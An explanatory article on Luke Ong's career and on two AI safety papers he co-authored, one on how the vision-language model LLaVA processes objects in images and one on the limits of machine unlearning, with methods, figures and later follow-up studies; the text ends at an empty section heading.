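# Luke Ong's work on vision-language model interpretability and machine unlearning

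## Luke Ong's career and the concepts behind his AI safety papers

C.-H. Luke Ong is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He has spent most of his career on the mathematical theory of programming languages, which covers what a program means and how a computer can check that it works as intended. Since 2024 he has also co-authored two papers on AI safety, though he led neither, and helped to steer two international statements of research priorities. One paper is about vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and produce text. The other is about machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest.

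### From Oxford to Singapore

Ong earned a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 1984 and a doctorate in computer science at Imperial College London in 1988. Oxford made him a lecturer in 1994, a reader in 2002 and a professor in 2004, according to the University of Oxford's *Bio* page, and he was a fellow of Merton College until he left in 2022. Oxford dates his earlier research fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, to 1992–1993, but the *Speaker* page of the conference Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW) gives 1988–1994.

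He joined NTU in August 2022 as a Distinguished University Professor and served as Vice President (Research) from January 2023 to April 2024. In May 2024 he moved to a newly created post, Vice President (AI and Digital Economy), and became founding dean of the College of Computing and Data Science. NTU's *Faculty at CCDS* page still listed him in both jobs in 2026. He is also chief scientist of AI Singapore, where he is responsible for fundamental research.

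His connection with Singapore's AI Safety Institute is less clear. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives his affiliation as NTU and the institute. The institute is in practice the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre that NTU hosts, working with a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its executive director, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), is Lam Kwok Yan, who also co-wrote the unlearning paper. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page lists no post for Ong, and no public page describes a research job for him there. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* page lists him as co-chair, with the head of IMDA, of a 15-member committee of officials, academics and company executives. This suggests that he helps oversee the host centre, but the list may be out of date because it names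 an earlier IMDA chief.

AI safety is a recent interest of Ong's. SICW lists it with security and probabilistic programming among his current subjects, but the keywords on NTU's *Dr. Luke Ong* page are nearly all about programs, logic and proof, and include neither AI safety nor interpretability.

### What a program means: the games of PCF

PCF is a tiny programming language that the logician Dana Scott devised in 1969. It has numbers, truth values, conditionals, recursion, and functions that can take other functions as input. Theorists study it because it is about the smallest language that has the difficulties of real functional programming.

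Two PCF programs are equivalent if replacing one with the other inside a larger program never changes the result. Nobody can check this by testing every larger program, because there are infinitely many. Theorists therefore wanted a *fully abstract* model, which assigns a mathematical object to each program so that two programs get the same object exactly when they are equivalent.

Scott's own model fell short because it contains functions that no PCF program can compute. One is "parallel or", which returns true as soon as either of its inputs is true, even if the other never finishes computing. PCF can't compute this function because it evaluates one thing at a time. Because the model includes it, the model gives different objects to some pairs of programs that differ only in how they would behave when given parallel or.

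Hyland and Ong (2000), in *On Full Abstraction for PCF*, found a model without such intruders. Ong and Martin Hyland, a Cambridge mathematician, had circulated a preliminary version in 1994. They treat a computation as a dialogue between two players, one representing the program and the other its surroundings. A player may ask a question only if the dialogue so far warrants it, and may give an answer only if the other player has asked for it. Hyland and Ong call these rules "Principles of Civil Conversation". A further rule makes the players answer the most recent open question first, which stops a program from jumping out of a calculation halfway. The program's player must also be *innocent*, meaning that each of its moves depends only on the part of the history relevant at that moment. This excludes hidden memory, such as a private count of calls to the function.

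The program "if x then x else false", where x is a truth value, returns the same result as the simpler program "x" on every input, and neither finishes if x never finishes. No larger PCF program can therefore tell them apart, but their dialogues differ. In both dialogues, the surrounding player starts by asking for the result. When x is true, the first program's player asks for x, receives "true", asks for x again, receives "true" again, and answers "true". The second program's player asks for x only once. Hyland and Ong therefore add a last step, in which they merge strategies that no opposing strategy can tell apart, and this gives both programs the same meaning. The model works because every finite strategy that obeys the rules belongs to some PCF program, which excludes parallel or.

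The guarantee covers every program in the language and every larger program that could contain it. However, Ralph Loader later proved that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, even in PCF restricted to truth values.

Ong shares credit for the result, though SICW's page calls it "his solution". Hyland was an equal partner, and Samson Abramsky, Radha Jagadeesan and Pasquale Malacaria independently reached a very similar model at the same time, as did Hanno Nickau. All six won the Alonzo Church Award in 2017.

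### Checking every run: higher-order recursion schemes

Ong's other well-known result does come with a procedure. In model checking, a computer decides whether a system satisfies a property in all its possible runs. The method began with systems with finitely many states. Functional programs, which can pass functions to other functions and recurse without limit, have infinitely many, so Ong and others studied them through *recursion schemes*. A recursion scheme is a short list of rewriting rules that generates one tree, usually infinite, whose branches can represent all the runs of a program.

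*Higher-order parity automata* has a two-line example:

```
S → F a b c
F x y z → x z (F x y (y z))
```

Rewriting repeatedly from S first gives `a c (F a b (b c))` and then `a c (a (b c) (F a b (b (b c))))`. Continuing without end produces a tree with an infinite spine of a's. The branch off the first a is c, the branch off the second is b followed by c, the branch off the third is two b's followed by c, and so on.

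Suppose a is a point where a program either leaves a loop or goes round again, b is reading a line from a file, and c is closing the file. If the program goes round the loop five times, it then reads five lines and closes the file. It can still close the file from every point it might reach, but not every run does so, because one run goes round the loop for ever. Testing would establish neither fact, since any test stops after finitely many steps and the tree never repeats itself exactly.

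In *On model-checking trees generated by higher-order recursion schemes*, Ong (2006) proved that an algorithm can answer all such questions, for every recursion scheme and every property expressible in the modal mu-calculus, a powerful logic for describing behaviour over time. Earlier researchers had proved this only for schemes that satisfy a restriction on their form called safety, which Ong removed. His proof drew on the innocent game semantics he had developed with Hyland, according to *Higher-Order Recursion Schemes and Collapsible Pushdown Automata* (2020). The proof did not establish what kind of abstract machine generates these trees, but later work co-authored by Ong supplied one.

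The order of a scheme measures how deeply it nests functions within functions. For order n, the problem is complete for n-EXPTIME, so the worst-case running time is a tower of n exponentials. For a scheme of order 3, if the top of the tower is just 4, the bound is 2 to the power 65,536. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, though particular programs may be far easier.

In his 2011 lectures, *Recursion Schemes and Games*, Ong explained how to apply the theorem to real functional programs by translating each program into a scheme and then checking the scheme. He contrasted this with type-based analysis, which scales well but is often imprecise, and with theorem proving, which is accurate but usually needs human help. The guarantee depends on how accurate the translation is. Whole numbers have no upper limit, so a program that computes with them needs an approximation first, and the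 proof then holds for the approximation.

### From proofs to experiments

This approach does not suit trained neural networks. A network's arithmetic is as precisely defined as a PCF program's, but nobody has formally stated what it means to recognise a dog in a photograph, so there is no statement to prove. Researchers run experiments instead. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) altered a VLM's internal workings while it processed 4,318 photographs and counted how often its answers changed. A proof about a recursion scheme covers even runs nobody has observed, but a count like this is evidence only about one model on one set of pictures, and other pictures may give different results.

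Ong's university and conference biographies do not describe his interest in interpretability as a continuation of his work on verification.

Two younger researchers did much of the work on the papers. Clement Neo, a research engineer at the Digital Trust Centre, conceived the VLM study and ran its experiments. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, was the main adviser on that study and led the unlearning paper.

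### Inside a transformer

The language models in both papers are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Neo and colleagues write the work of one layer, at one token position, as a sum:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l−1) is the vector from the layer below, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part, and f(l) is the output of a small network called the feed-forward part. Each layer adds these outputs to the vector and passes the sum on. This running total is called the *residual stream*. It has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so researchers can compare the vector at any layer with the final one.

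*Attention* moves information between positions. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so information from neighbouring words reaches a word only through attention. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V. Each position produces a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The model compares one position's query with the keys of the others to get scores, then divides them by √d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. For example, if two positions score 2 and 0, they get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.

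M is a mask that adds zero to a position's scores for itself and earlier positions, and minus infinity to its scores for later ones. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so no token can use the text that follows it. An experimenter can block any other connection the same way.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an *output matrix*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

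### How a picture gets in

A language model of this kind accepts only vectors of the right length. LLaVA 1.5, the VLM that Neo and colleagues studied most closely, first crops a picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. An *image encoder* called CLIP, itself a transformer, turns these into 576 vectors. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. A small network called the *adapter* then converts each of CLIP's vectors into one of the length the language model accepts.

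The results are 576 *visual tokens*, one for each patch. LLaVA puts them before the tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence as it would a sentence. The language model contains more than 95 per cent of LLaVA 1.5's parameters (the numbers set during training), so the study concentrates on it.

The visual token for a patch of dog may not contain the information about the dog. CLIP's encoder has no attention mask, so every patch can take in information from every other patch before the language model receives the tokens. A token for a corner of sky could contain a description of the whole scene. Visual tokens also don't correspond to words, and decoding one through the vocabulary as it leaves the adapter produces nothing meaningful.

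### Taking things apart

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to identify the internal steps by which a neural network produces its output. Observing the network is rarely enough, because a vector may contain information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene. In an *ablation*, they replace part of the model's internal state with an uninformative value and see what the model can no longer do. Neo and colleagues replace chosen visual tokens with an average visual token computed from 50,000 images. Replacing them with zeros would be riskier. Visual tokens are typically much larger vectors than text tokens, so a row of zeros would be unlike anything the model had processed, and a wrong answer might mean only that the strange input had disrupted it. Using the average reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, so an ablation also needs a comparison with randomly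 chosen tokens. If an ablation changes nothing, the model may have had the same information elsewhere.

Machine unlearning also alters a model's insides, but the aim is a lasting change. Barez and colleagues define it through a "forget corpus", a set of examples of what the model should forget. Afterwards the model should neither show nor retain the knowledge or behaviour in those examples, and it should do as well as before on everything unrelated. Learning to refuse a question doesn't meet this definition, because the model may still retain the knowledge needed to answer it. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make a text more probable, and the simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts it to make the forget corpus less probable. Much of the early work dealt with privacy, where someone asks a company to delete their data and the target is a known set of records. In AI safety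 the target may be an ability, such as helping to make a weapon, and it's much less clear which examples would define it.

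## 2024: how a vision-language model processes the objects in an image

Neo and colleagues released their VLM paper in October 2024 and published it the next year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They credit Ong with contributing to the writing and the literature review. Neo conceived the study and ran its experiments during an AI safety internship.

To name a dog in a photograph, LLaVA 1.5 has to move information about the dog from the 576 visual tokens to the last position in the sequence, where it produces its answer. The experiments test which tokens contain that information, whether it comes to resemble words inside the language model, and how it reaches the last position.

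### Removing an object's tokens

Earlier research on image transformers suggested two places where LLaVA might hold information about the dog. Sonia Joseph and Neel Nanda had found that the vector for a patch often comes to resemble the class of the object in that patch, which would make the dog's own patches important. Timothée Darcet and colleagues had found that some image encoders, including a version of CLIP, seem to store information about the whole picture in a few background patches with unusually large vectors. Researchers call the visual tokens from such patches *register tokens*. If LLaVA relies on them, it could still report a dog after every patch of the dog is removed.

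The photographs came from COCO, a public collection in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. Neo and colleagues chose pictures with fewer than four labelled objects. The target object had to be small, between 1,000 and 2,000 pixels, and the only one of its kind in the picture. A VLM can often guess an object, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor, from its surroundings. To exclude such guesses, the team covered the target with noise and kept a picture only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the covered version. This left the 4,318 pictures.

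They then replaced chosen visual tokens with the average token:

e′ᵢ = ē if i is in S, and e′ᵢ = eᵢ if it is not

Here eᵢ is the visual token for patch i, S is the set of patches under test, and ē is the average token.

The experimenters prompted the model in three ways. They gave it the instruction "Describe the image" and checked whether the description still named the object. They asked "Is there a [object] in this image?" and checked whether "Yes" had become "No". For 100 hand-picked pictures, they asked an open question such as "What is on the truck?", began the model's answer with "It is a", and checked the next word.

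For comparison, they also removed either random tokens or those that integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, ranked as most important to the answer "Yes". The table gives the share of LLaVA 1.5's correct identifications that became wrong after the removal.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
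| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Highest gradient scores | 100 | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Object information is clearly concentrated in one region. Removing 33 tokens on and around the object did about as much damage as removing the 100 tokens with the highest gradient scores, while removing 40 random tokens did almost none. The gradient method is a fairer comparison on the yes/no question than on the others, because it selected tokens for their effect on "Yes". Removing the object's region still did more damage on that question, but by a smaller margin.

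Neo and colleagues state in their abstract that accuracy drops by "over 70%" without the object-specific tokens. This holds only if the neighbouring tokens count as object-specific, and even then not for the yes/no question. LLaVA 1.5 never lost more than a third of its correct answers when only the object's own tokens were removed.

It is unclear why the neighbours matter so much. CLIP may spread information about an object into adjacent patches, or removing a wider area may take away context that helps the model recognise what is left. Removing a solid block of 33 tokens elsewhere in the picture would have been a closer comparison than removing scattered tokens, whose neighbours usually remain.

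The register tokens made little difference, but there were only about three of them per picture. LLaVA evidently doesn't need them to identify a small object. They may still contain information about the object that is also in other tokens, and they may matter more for questions about the whole scene.

The LLaVA 1.5 results also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 pictures, judging by the percentages. Apart from the random ablations, every figure for descriptions and yes/no questions matches a whole number of pictures out of 39. For example, the 72 per cent is 71.79 before rounding, which is 28 out of 39. The figures for random ablations match whole numbers out of 41, and those for open questions match whole numbers out of 90. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but if it is right, the true rate behind the 72 per cent could be anywhere from about 56 to 83 per cent.

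But the main finding probably doesn't depend on those few pictures. Neo and colleagues repeated the ablations on LLaVA-Phi, a related VLM with a different language model, and the percentages for it are consistent with much larger samples of about 1,140 descriptions and 488 yes/no questions. When they removed the object and adjacent tokens, LLaVA-Phi lost 83 per cent of its correct descriptions and 86 per cent of its correct yes/no answers.

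### Reading visual tokens as words

A visual token matches no word when it leaves the adapter. To see whether this changes inside the language model, Neo and colleagues used the *logit lens*, a method that a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020. It applies the model's output matrix at every layer instead of only the last:

scores = W hᵢ(l)

Here hᵢ(l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, and W is the matrix. The token with the highest score is the one that most closely matches hᵢ(l).

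This works on text because training makes a language model predict the next token at every position, so the vectors gradually approach the one for the predicted token. But LLaVA's training never required it to predict anything at image positions.

The method worked even though nobody had trained the model to label patches of a picture with words. In a photograph of a person in a patterned sweater, positions over the sweater decoded in the later layers to "swe", presumably the start of "sweater", and to "diam" and "cross", which match its pattern.

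To measure how common this is, Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs with much larger objects, of 20,000 to 30,000 pixels. In each picture's best layer, an average of 23.7 per cent of the positions over the object decoded to the name of its class. The best layer was on average about the 26th of 33.

Choosing the best layer separately for each picture raises the figure. Suppose one picture scores 30 per cent at layer 24 and 10 per cent at layer 27, and another picture scores the reverse. Using the best layer for each picture gives an average of 30 per cent, while using the same layer for both gives 20 per cent. The strict scoring, however, lowers the figure, since "diam" counts as a miss even though it is a sensible description of a sweater.

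The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM from another developer, gave 6.5 per cent. Neo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards words is a general property of VLMs with adapters. The Qwen result is weak support for this, although the best layers were again late ones.

The logit lens may also find words that have no effect on the answer. In a picture of apples, it found numbers, possibly counts of the apples, at background positions. When the experimenters ablated the tokens at those positions, the model's description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared. The language model had apparently produced the numbers itself, from information elsewhere.

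Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, independently found similar words in LLaVA 1.5 and tested whether these words affect the output. For each object, they took the highest probability that the logit lens gave its name at any visual token in any layer. This score was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. A patch-by-patch map of the scores also outlined objects. It labelled 76 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background on a standard test, against 67 per cent for a map from LLaVA's attention weights. This supports the finding that information about an object stays near that object.

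They then erased objects by editing the vectors at the visual positions:

k′ = k − α (k·t / |t|²) t

Here k is the vector at a visual position and t is the language model's vector for the object's name. When α is 1, the edit removes the part of k that points in the direction of t. A larger α subtracts more than that part. Vectors that don't point towards t at all stay unchanged.

On LLaVA, with α at 3.5, the edit removed 86 per cent of the hallucinated objects (those the model had mentioned that weren't in the picture) and only 7 per cent of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues had picked a strength that spared real objects, and much stronger edits turned the captions into nonsense. Even so, the result shows that the word-like part of a visual token can change what the model writes, which the logit lens alone can't establish.

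When Jiang and colleagues used the edit to erase the objects with low scores, the number of hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions of 500 pictures fell from 583 to 444.

### Blocking the way to the answer

In the last of the three experiments, Neo and colleagues used *attention knockout* to study how object information gets from the visual tokens to the answer. This method uses the attention mask to stop one position from taking information from another in chosen layers. Unlike ablation, it leaves the tokens themselves intact. Mor Geva, one of the paper's advisers, had introduced it with others for text-only models.

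Neo and colleagues blocked the flow of information between tokens in LLaVA 1.5 on the 100 open questions, mostly in about ten layers at a time. A relative performance of 1.00 means that blocking did no harm, and 0 means that every answer became wrong. When they stopped the last position from drawing on the object and adjacent tokens, performance stayed at about 1.00 in the early layers but fell to 0.90 in the middle layers and 0.82 in layers 15 to 24. Doing this in all layers at once reduced it to 0.67. Blocking all the other visual tokens instead did the most harm in the first ten layers, where performance fell to 0.88. They concluded that the model takes in context early and information about the object later.

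But a score of 0.67 means that the model kept two thirds of its performance with no direct connection to the object's region in any layer. Removing the same tokens altogether had reduced correct answers to these questions by 87 per cent, so most of the information about the object must be able to reach the answer indirectly. It can pass through the question's words, through visual tokens that come after the object, or through the words "It is" at the start of the answer. The experiment doesn't separate these routes.

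It did test one indirect route. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, had studied factual questions, such as which city a pictured building is in. They found that in LLaVA's first layer, the words that refer to the picture ("this building") drew most heavily on the last 36 or so visual tokens. They hypothesised that these tokens summarise the picture, but left this for others to test.

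Neo and colleagues therefore blocked the last row of visual tokens from drawing on the others. Performance stayed at 1.00, no matter which layers they did this in. So LLaVA doesn't depend on the language model building a summary in that row to answer these questions.

The summary could still exist before the language model runs, because CLIP lets every patch draw on every other. This is also the more natural reading of a pattern that appears in the first layer. The last row has only 24 tokens, so it doesn't include all the tokens Basu and colleagues identified. The ablations are better evidence against a summary. They left the last row intact unless the object was near the bottom of the picture, and the model still lost most of its correct answers. A factual question about a landmark may work differently from a question about what is on a bench.

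### Two routes for visual information

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month later. They also used attention knockout, testing four models of the LLaVA family, including LLaVA 1.5, on six types of question with about 920 examples of each. Blocking attention from the last position to the image barely changed the probability of the right answer for five of the six types, but blocking attention from the question's words to the image in the earliest layers reduced it by about 60 per cent on average.

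In their account, the question's words first take in general information from the whole image and then, around layer 10, information from the regions the question is about. The last position gets its information from the question's words. Only one type of question showed any direct flow from image to answer, and the flow was slight. Questions of this type were open questions about a single object, such as which part of the image a dog is in. The other types offered two options, compared objects or asked for a logical judgement.

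The difference in questions may explain the difference in results. In July 2026, Salazar, Frank and colleagues tested this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* without blocking anything. They used *activation patching*, which means copying internal activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. They took pairs of photographs with the same question but different answers, for example two people holding different things. They ran the model on one photograph while replacing the activations at the question's words with those from the other. If the answer follows the second photograph, the information came through the words; otherwise, it came straight from the visual tokens.

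They reused Neo and colleagues' object questions. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a much newer model than LLaVA 1.5, the answer followed the visual tokens in 97 per cent of 61 pairs. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the answer followed the words in 91 per cent of pairs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also moved object recognition towards the indirect route. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who listed options in half of their question types.

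This supports the claim that models take an object's identity directly from the visual tokens when they answer a simple open question. Salazar and colleagues got the same result on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and a similar pattern on InternVL3.5, another newer model family. The claim no longer holds for visual information in general, because the route that information takes through the model depends on the task and the wording.

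They also found a problem with attention knockout, the method behind the original claim. On Qwen3-VL-4B, blocking the direct route in every layer did not harm object recognition, although patching had shown that the model normally uses that route. The activations at the question's words contain a spare copy of the information. When the researchers gave the model pure noise as a picture and inserted these activations from a normal run, it still named the right object in 82 per cent of 144 cases. Knockout therefore shows whether a model can manage without a connection, not whether it normally uses it.

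Neo and colleagues ran their ablations only on LLaVA 1.5 and LLaVA-Phi. Salazar and colleagues replaced all the visual tokens at once, so their work can't show whether object information stays in the object's own patches in newer models.

One result for LLaVA 1.5 remains hard to explain. Salazar and colleagues found that the model named every shape correctly in simple drawings of coloured shapes. Blocking the direct route lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Blocking the question's words from the picture lowered it by 75.5 points to 24.5 per cent, exactly its score with no picture, even though the direct route was still open. Yet patching gave broadly the same result for LLaVA 1.5 as for Qwen3-VL, with object identity coming directly from the visual tokens. The last position may be able to use the visual tokens only after the question's words have received information from the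 picture other than the shape's identity, or cutting so many connections may simply disrupt an older model.

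## January 2025: the limits of machine unlearning for AI safety

In Ong's other AI safety paper (Barez et al., January 2025), he and 18 co-authors argued that machine unlearning can help make AI safe but is not enough on its own. They reviewed earlier research and ran no new experiments.

Barez, who led the project, wrote most of the text. The contribution statement covers 12 of the 19 authors, but not Ong. According to a note on the first page, the main contributors are in the first and last rows of the author list, and Ong is in neither. His part in the work is therefore unknown. Barez had given a talk on unlearning at NTU in August 2024, which ended with a discussion of possible collaboration between NTU and Oxford, according to NTU's *Research talk* (2024). Ong may have joined as a result, but NTU's account doesn't mention him. The paper is the only one on unlearning identified under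 his name.

### Three ways to make a model forget

*Gradient ascent* maximises the model's loss on the forget corpus:

L = −E[log M(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer to forget, M(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer, and E is the average over the corpus. The loss is 0.105 when the probability is 0.9, 4.61 when it is 0.01, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. The loss has no upper limit, so the training has no endpoint.

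In ordinary training, the corrections shrink as the model approaches the right answer, but in gradient ascent they grow as the model forgets it. The correction to the answer's score, before softmax turns it into a probability, is proportional to 1 minus the probability. This factor rises almost tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.99, as the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Because the same parameters also serve other purposes, the model can lose unrelated abilities or collapse. Researchers usually add a second term that penalises mistakes on text the model should still handle well, but this protects only what that text represents.

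*Task-vector subtraction* starts by making the problem worse. Developers train a copy of the model on the forget corpus, compare the copy's parameters with the original's, and move the original in the opposite direction:

θᵤ = θ − λ(θ_f − θ)

Here θ stands for the original parameters, θ_f for the copy's and θᵤ for the unlearned model's. The difference in brackets is the task vector, and λ sets how far to move. If a parameter is 0.50 in the original and 0.56 in the copy, the result is 0.44 when λ is 1 and 0.32 when λ is 3. The method is easy to apply, but a small λ may leave the knowledge in place and a large one may damage everything else.

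*Representation misdirection* works on the vectors inside the model. Training minimises

L = ‖h(x_f) − r‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the vector at a chosen layer of the new model, h₀ is the same vector in the original, x_f is text to forget, x_r is text to retain, r is a fixed random vector and α is a weight. The first term pushes the model's representation of the unwanted subject towards noise, and the second holds everything else in place. The later layers then have little to work with when the subject comes up. However, the researcher Andy Arditi found that much of the effect comes from noise that the model adds to the residual stream when it detects the subject. The knowledge itself may still be there.

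The unlearning methods Barez and colleagues list also include fine-tuning a model to refuse questions and putting instructions in its prompt. Neither fits their own definition, and prompt instructions don't change the model's parameters.

### Deleting data and removing an ability

Barez and colleagues mainly argue that unlearning is better suited to removing data than to removing abilities. They rank removal tasks by difficulty. The easiest is removing the effect of particular training examples, such as one person's records. Removing general knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and it is harder still when the knowledge is dangerous only if certain people use it. The hardest is removing abilities that arise from a combination of many skills.

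Barez and colleagues call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because a person can specify exactly what to remove, such as 20 emails they want a company to delete. By contrast, nobody can list all the texts from which a model learned to find weaknesses in software, because ordinary programming manuals contributed too. Even for privacy, data protection law treats data as either deleted or not, while existing tests can only establish that deletion is probable.

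Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, have since put a similar distinction into mathematical terms. Let A be the training method, D the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example in D of the concept or behaviour that S illustrates. They define two goals:

- *Untraining* should give a model indistinguishable from A(D \ S), one trained on everything except the forget set.
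- *Unlearning* should give a model indistinguishable from A(D \ S_full), one that never trained on any example of the concept.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 dog photographs and the forget set contains three of them. Untraining should leave a model that recognises dogs about as well as before, and may not change it at all, because the model can learn the same thing from the other 9,997. Unlearning should leave a model that recognises dogs no better than one that never trained on dog photographs. The two goals coincide only if the forget set contains every dog photograph in the training data.

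The distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite an experiment in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the researchers knew only some of the corrupted training examples. Three of those researchers, Ameya Prabhu, Amartya Sanyal and Philip Torr, also co-wrote the unlearning paper with Ong.

Some abilities fall outside both definitions. A model can learn to detect edges from almost any picture, for example, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out. This supports Barez and colleagues on the hardest cases. But Triantafillou and colleagues count dangerous knowledge as a proper target for unlearning, because it can have recognisable sources in the training data. Such knowledge may therefore be easier to unlearn than Barez and colleagues suggest.

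### Why an ability is hard to remove

A model can combine harmless knowledge into a harmful ability. If developers remove every example of a software attack, the model may still work out an attack from basic programming, and removing the programming as well would make the model much less useful. This problem should become more serious as models get better at reasoning.

However, a model does not automatically rebuild a removed ability from those it keeps. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while preserving addition and subtraction. With one method, the model still answered 80 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, but only 1.3 per cent of the multiplication and division problems. It did not reconstruct multiplication from addition, even though multiplying whole numbers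 is repeated addition, but a model that can reason at length might do so.

Another difficulty is *dual-use knowledge*, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. The details of a software flaw help attackers exploit it and security teams fix it. A model that can't recognise such a flaw may also introduce one into the code it writes. Barez and colleagues conclude that some safeguards may need the knowledge that developers want to remove. This is their strongest argument, because even a perfect unlearning method would take that knowledge away from defenders.

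Damage can also accumulate, because removal requests arrive over time and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already harmed. If each round reduced a model's performance by 1 per cent, about 60 per cent of it would remain after 50 rounds. Developers could collect requests and process them together, but Barez and colleagues leave open whether that works better.

Finally, a test may not distinguish a model that has lost some knowledge from one that has stopped showing it. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports a method that cut a small model's compliance with hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4 per cent. But the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 49.3 to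 48.0 per cent. The researchers concluded that they had mostly taught the model to refuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part of the same multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a model has the knowledge, and a model that rarely complies with requests may still have it.

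Tests can also miss collateral damage. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), common benchmarks use questions far from the removed subject to check what a model has retained. A model could therefore lose much safe, closely related knowledge and still get a high general score.

### Finding knowledge inside the model

Barez and colleagues describe two uses for interpretability in unlearning. The first is to locate the knowledge before changing the model. Some researchers have used integrated gradients, the attribution method that Neo and colleagues used for comparison, to find the neurons that contribute most to private information in a model's output, and then masked those neurons. Others have traced factual recall to particular feed-forward layers and restricted unlearning to those layers. A narrower change should do less harm elsewhere, provided the knowledge is confined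 to the part being changed.

The other job is to check the result of unlearning without relying on the model's answers. Mor Geva, who advised on both of Ong's AI safety papers, and her colleagues identified vectors among a model's parameters that correspond strongly to particular concepts. They then measured how much unlearning changed those vectors. If a model stops discussing a subject but the vectors stay nearly the same, the model probably still has the knowledge.

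This check can find surviving knowledge more easily than it can prove that none is left, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place. Salazar and colleagues found an example in Qwen3-VL, which held a spare copy of an object's identity. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still poorly understand how individual parameters relate to the concepts they help to represent. They call for tools that predict how a change will spread through a network, and for formal verification that it stays within safe limits. Formal verification is close to Ong's own field, but the contribution statement does not connect him with the proposal.

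### Warnings without evidence

Barez and colleagues support several of the paper's most striking warnings with neither a citation nor an experiment. They warn that removing weapons knowledge may lead a model to find new production routes that are harder to detect, that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model harder to change later, and that a safety measure in one domain may create weaknesses in another. They later call these possibilities "observations", although they report no cases of them.

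The paper also gives no direct evidence that harmless knowledge can combine into a harmful ability. The argument is plausible, since people do the same thing, but its importance depends on how often models do so after unlearning, which Barez and colleagues do not measure. The passage on accumulating damage cites research on repeated requests but gives no figures for the damage.

The paper's language is sometimes stronger than its evidence justifies. It calls the limits "fundamental" and "inherent" but doesn't prove that every method must fail. Much of its evidence concerns methods from 2024, and better methods could overcome some of the problems.

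### Exact deletion in large models

Later work strongly supports the claim that deleting data is possible. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded every detail of a training run that could affect its result, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete some examples, the system returns to a saved copy of the model from before it was trained on any of them. It then repeats the rest of the run, replacing those examples with blank ones that have no effect on training.

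Abdullah X tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters by deleting a random 5 per cent of the examples. Every parameter matched, bit for bit, the result of a separate training run without those examples. This is the strongest kind of evidence for deletion. But the guarantee applies only if developers had already recorded the training, and the tests covered only further training of existing models.

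The method can also require repeating much of the training. If the deleted examples are scattered at random, training must restart from the earliest one. Even with a saved copy at every step, one deletion means repeating half the run on average, and nine mean repeating 90 per cent. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 180 papers. Methods built into training can give verifiable guarantees, but nobody can apply them to a model that is already trained.

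Exact deletion is also what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. A model can perfectly match one that was never trained on the deleted examples and still have dangerous knowledge that it learned from other examples.

### Can removal last?

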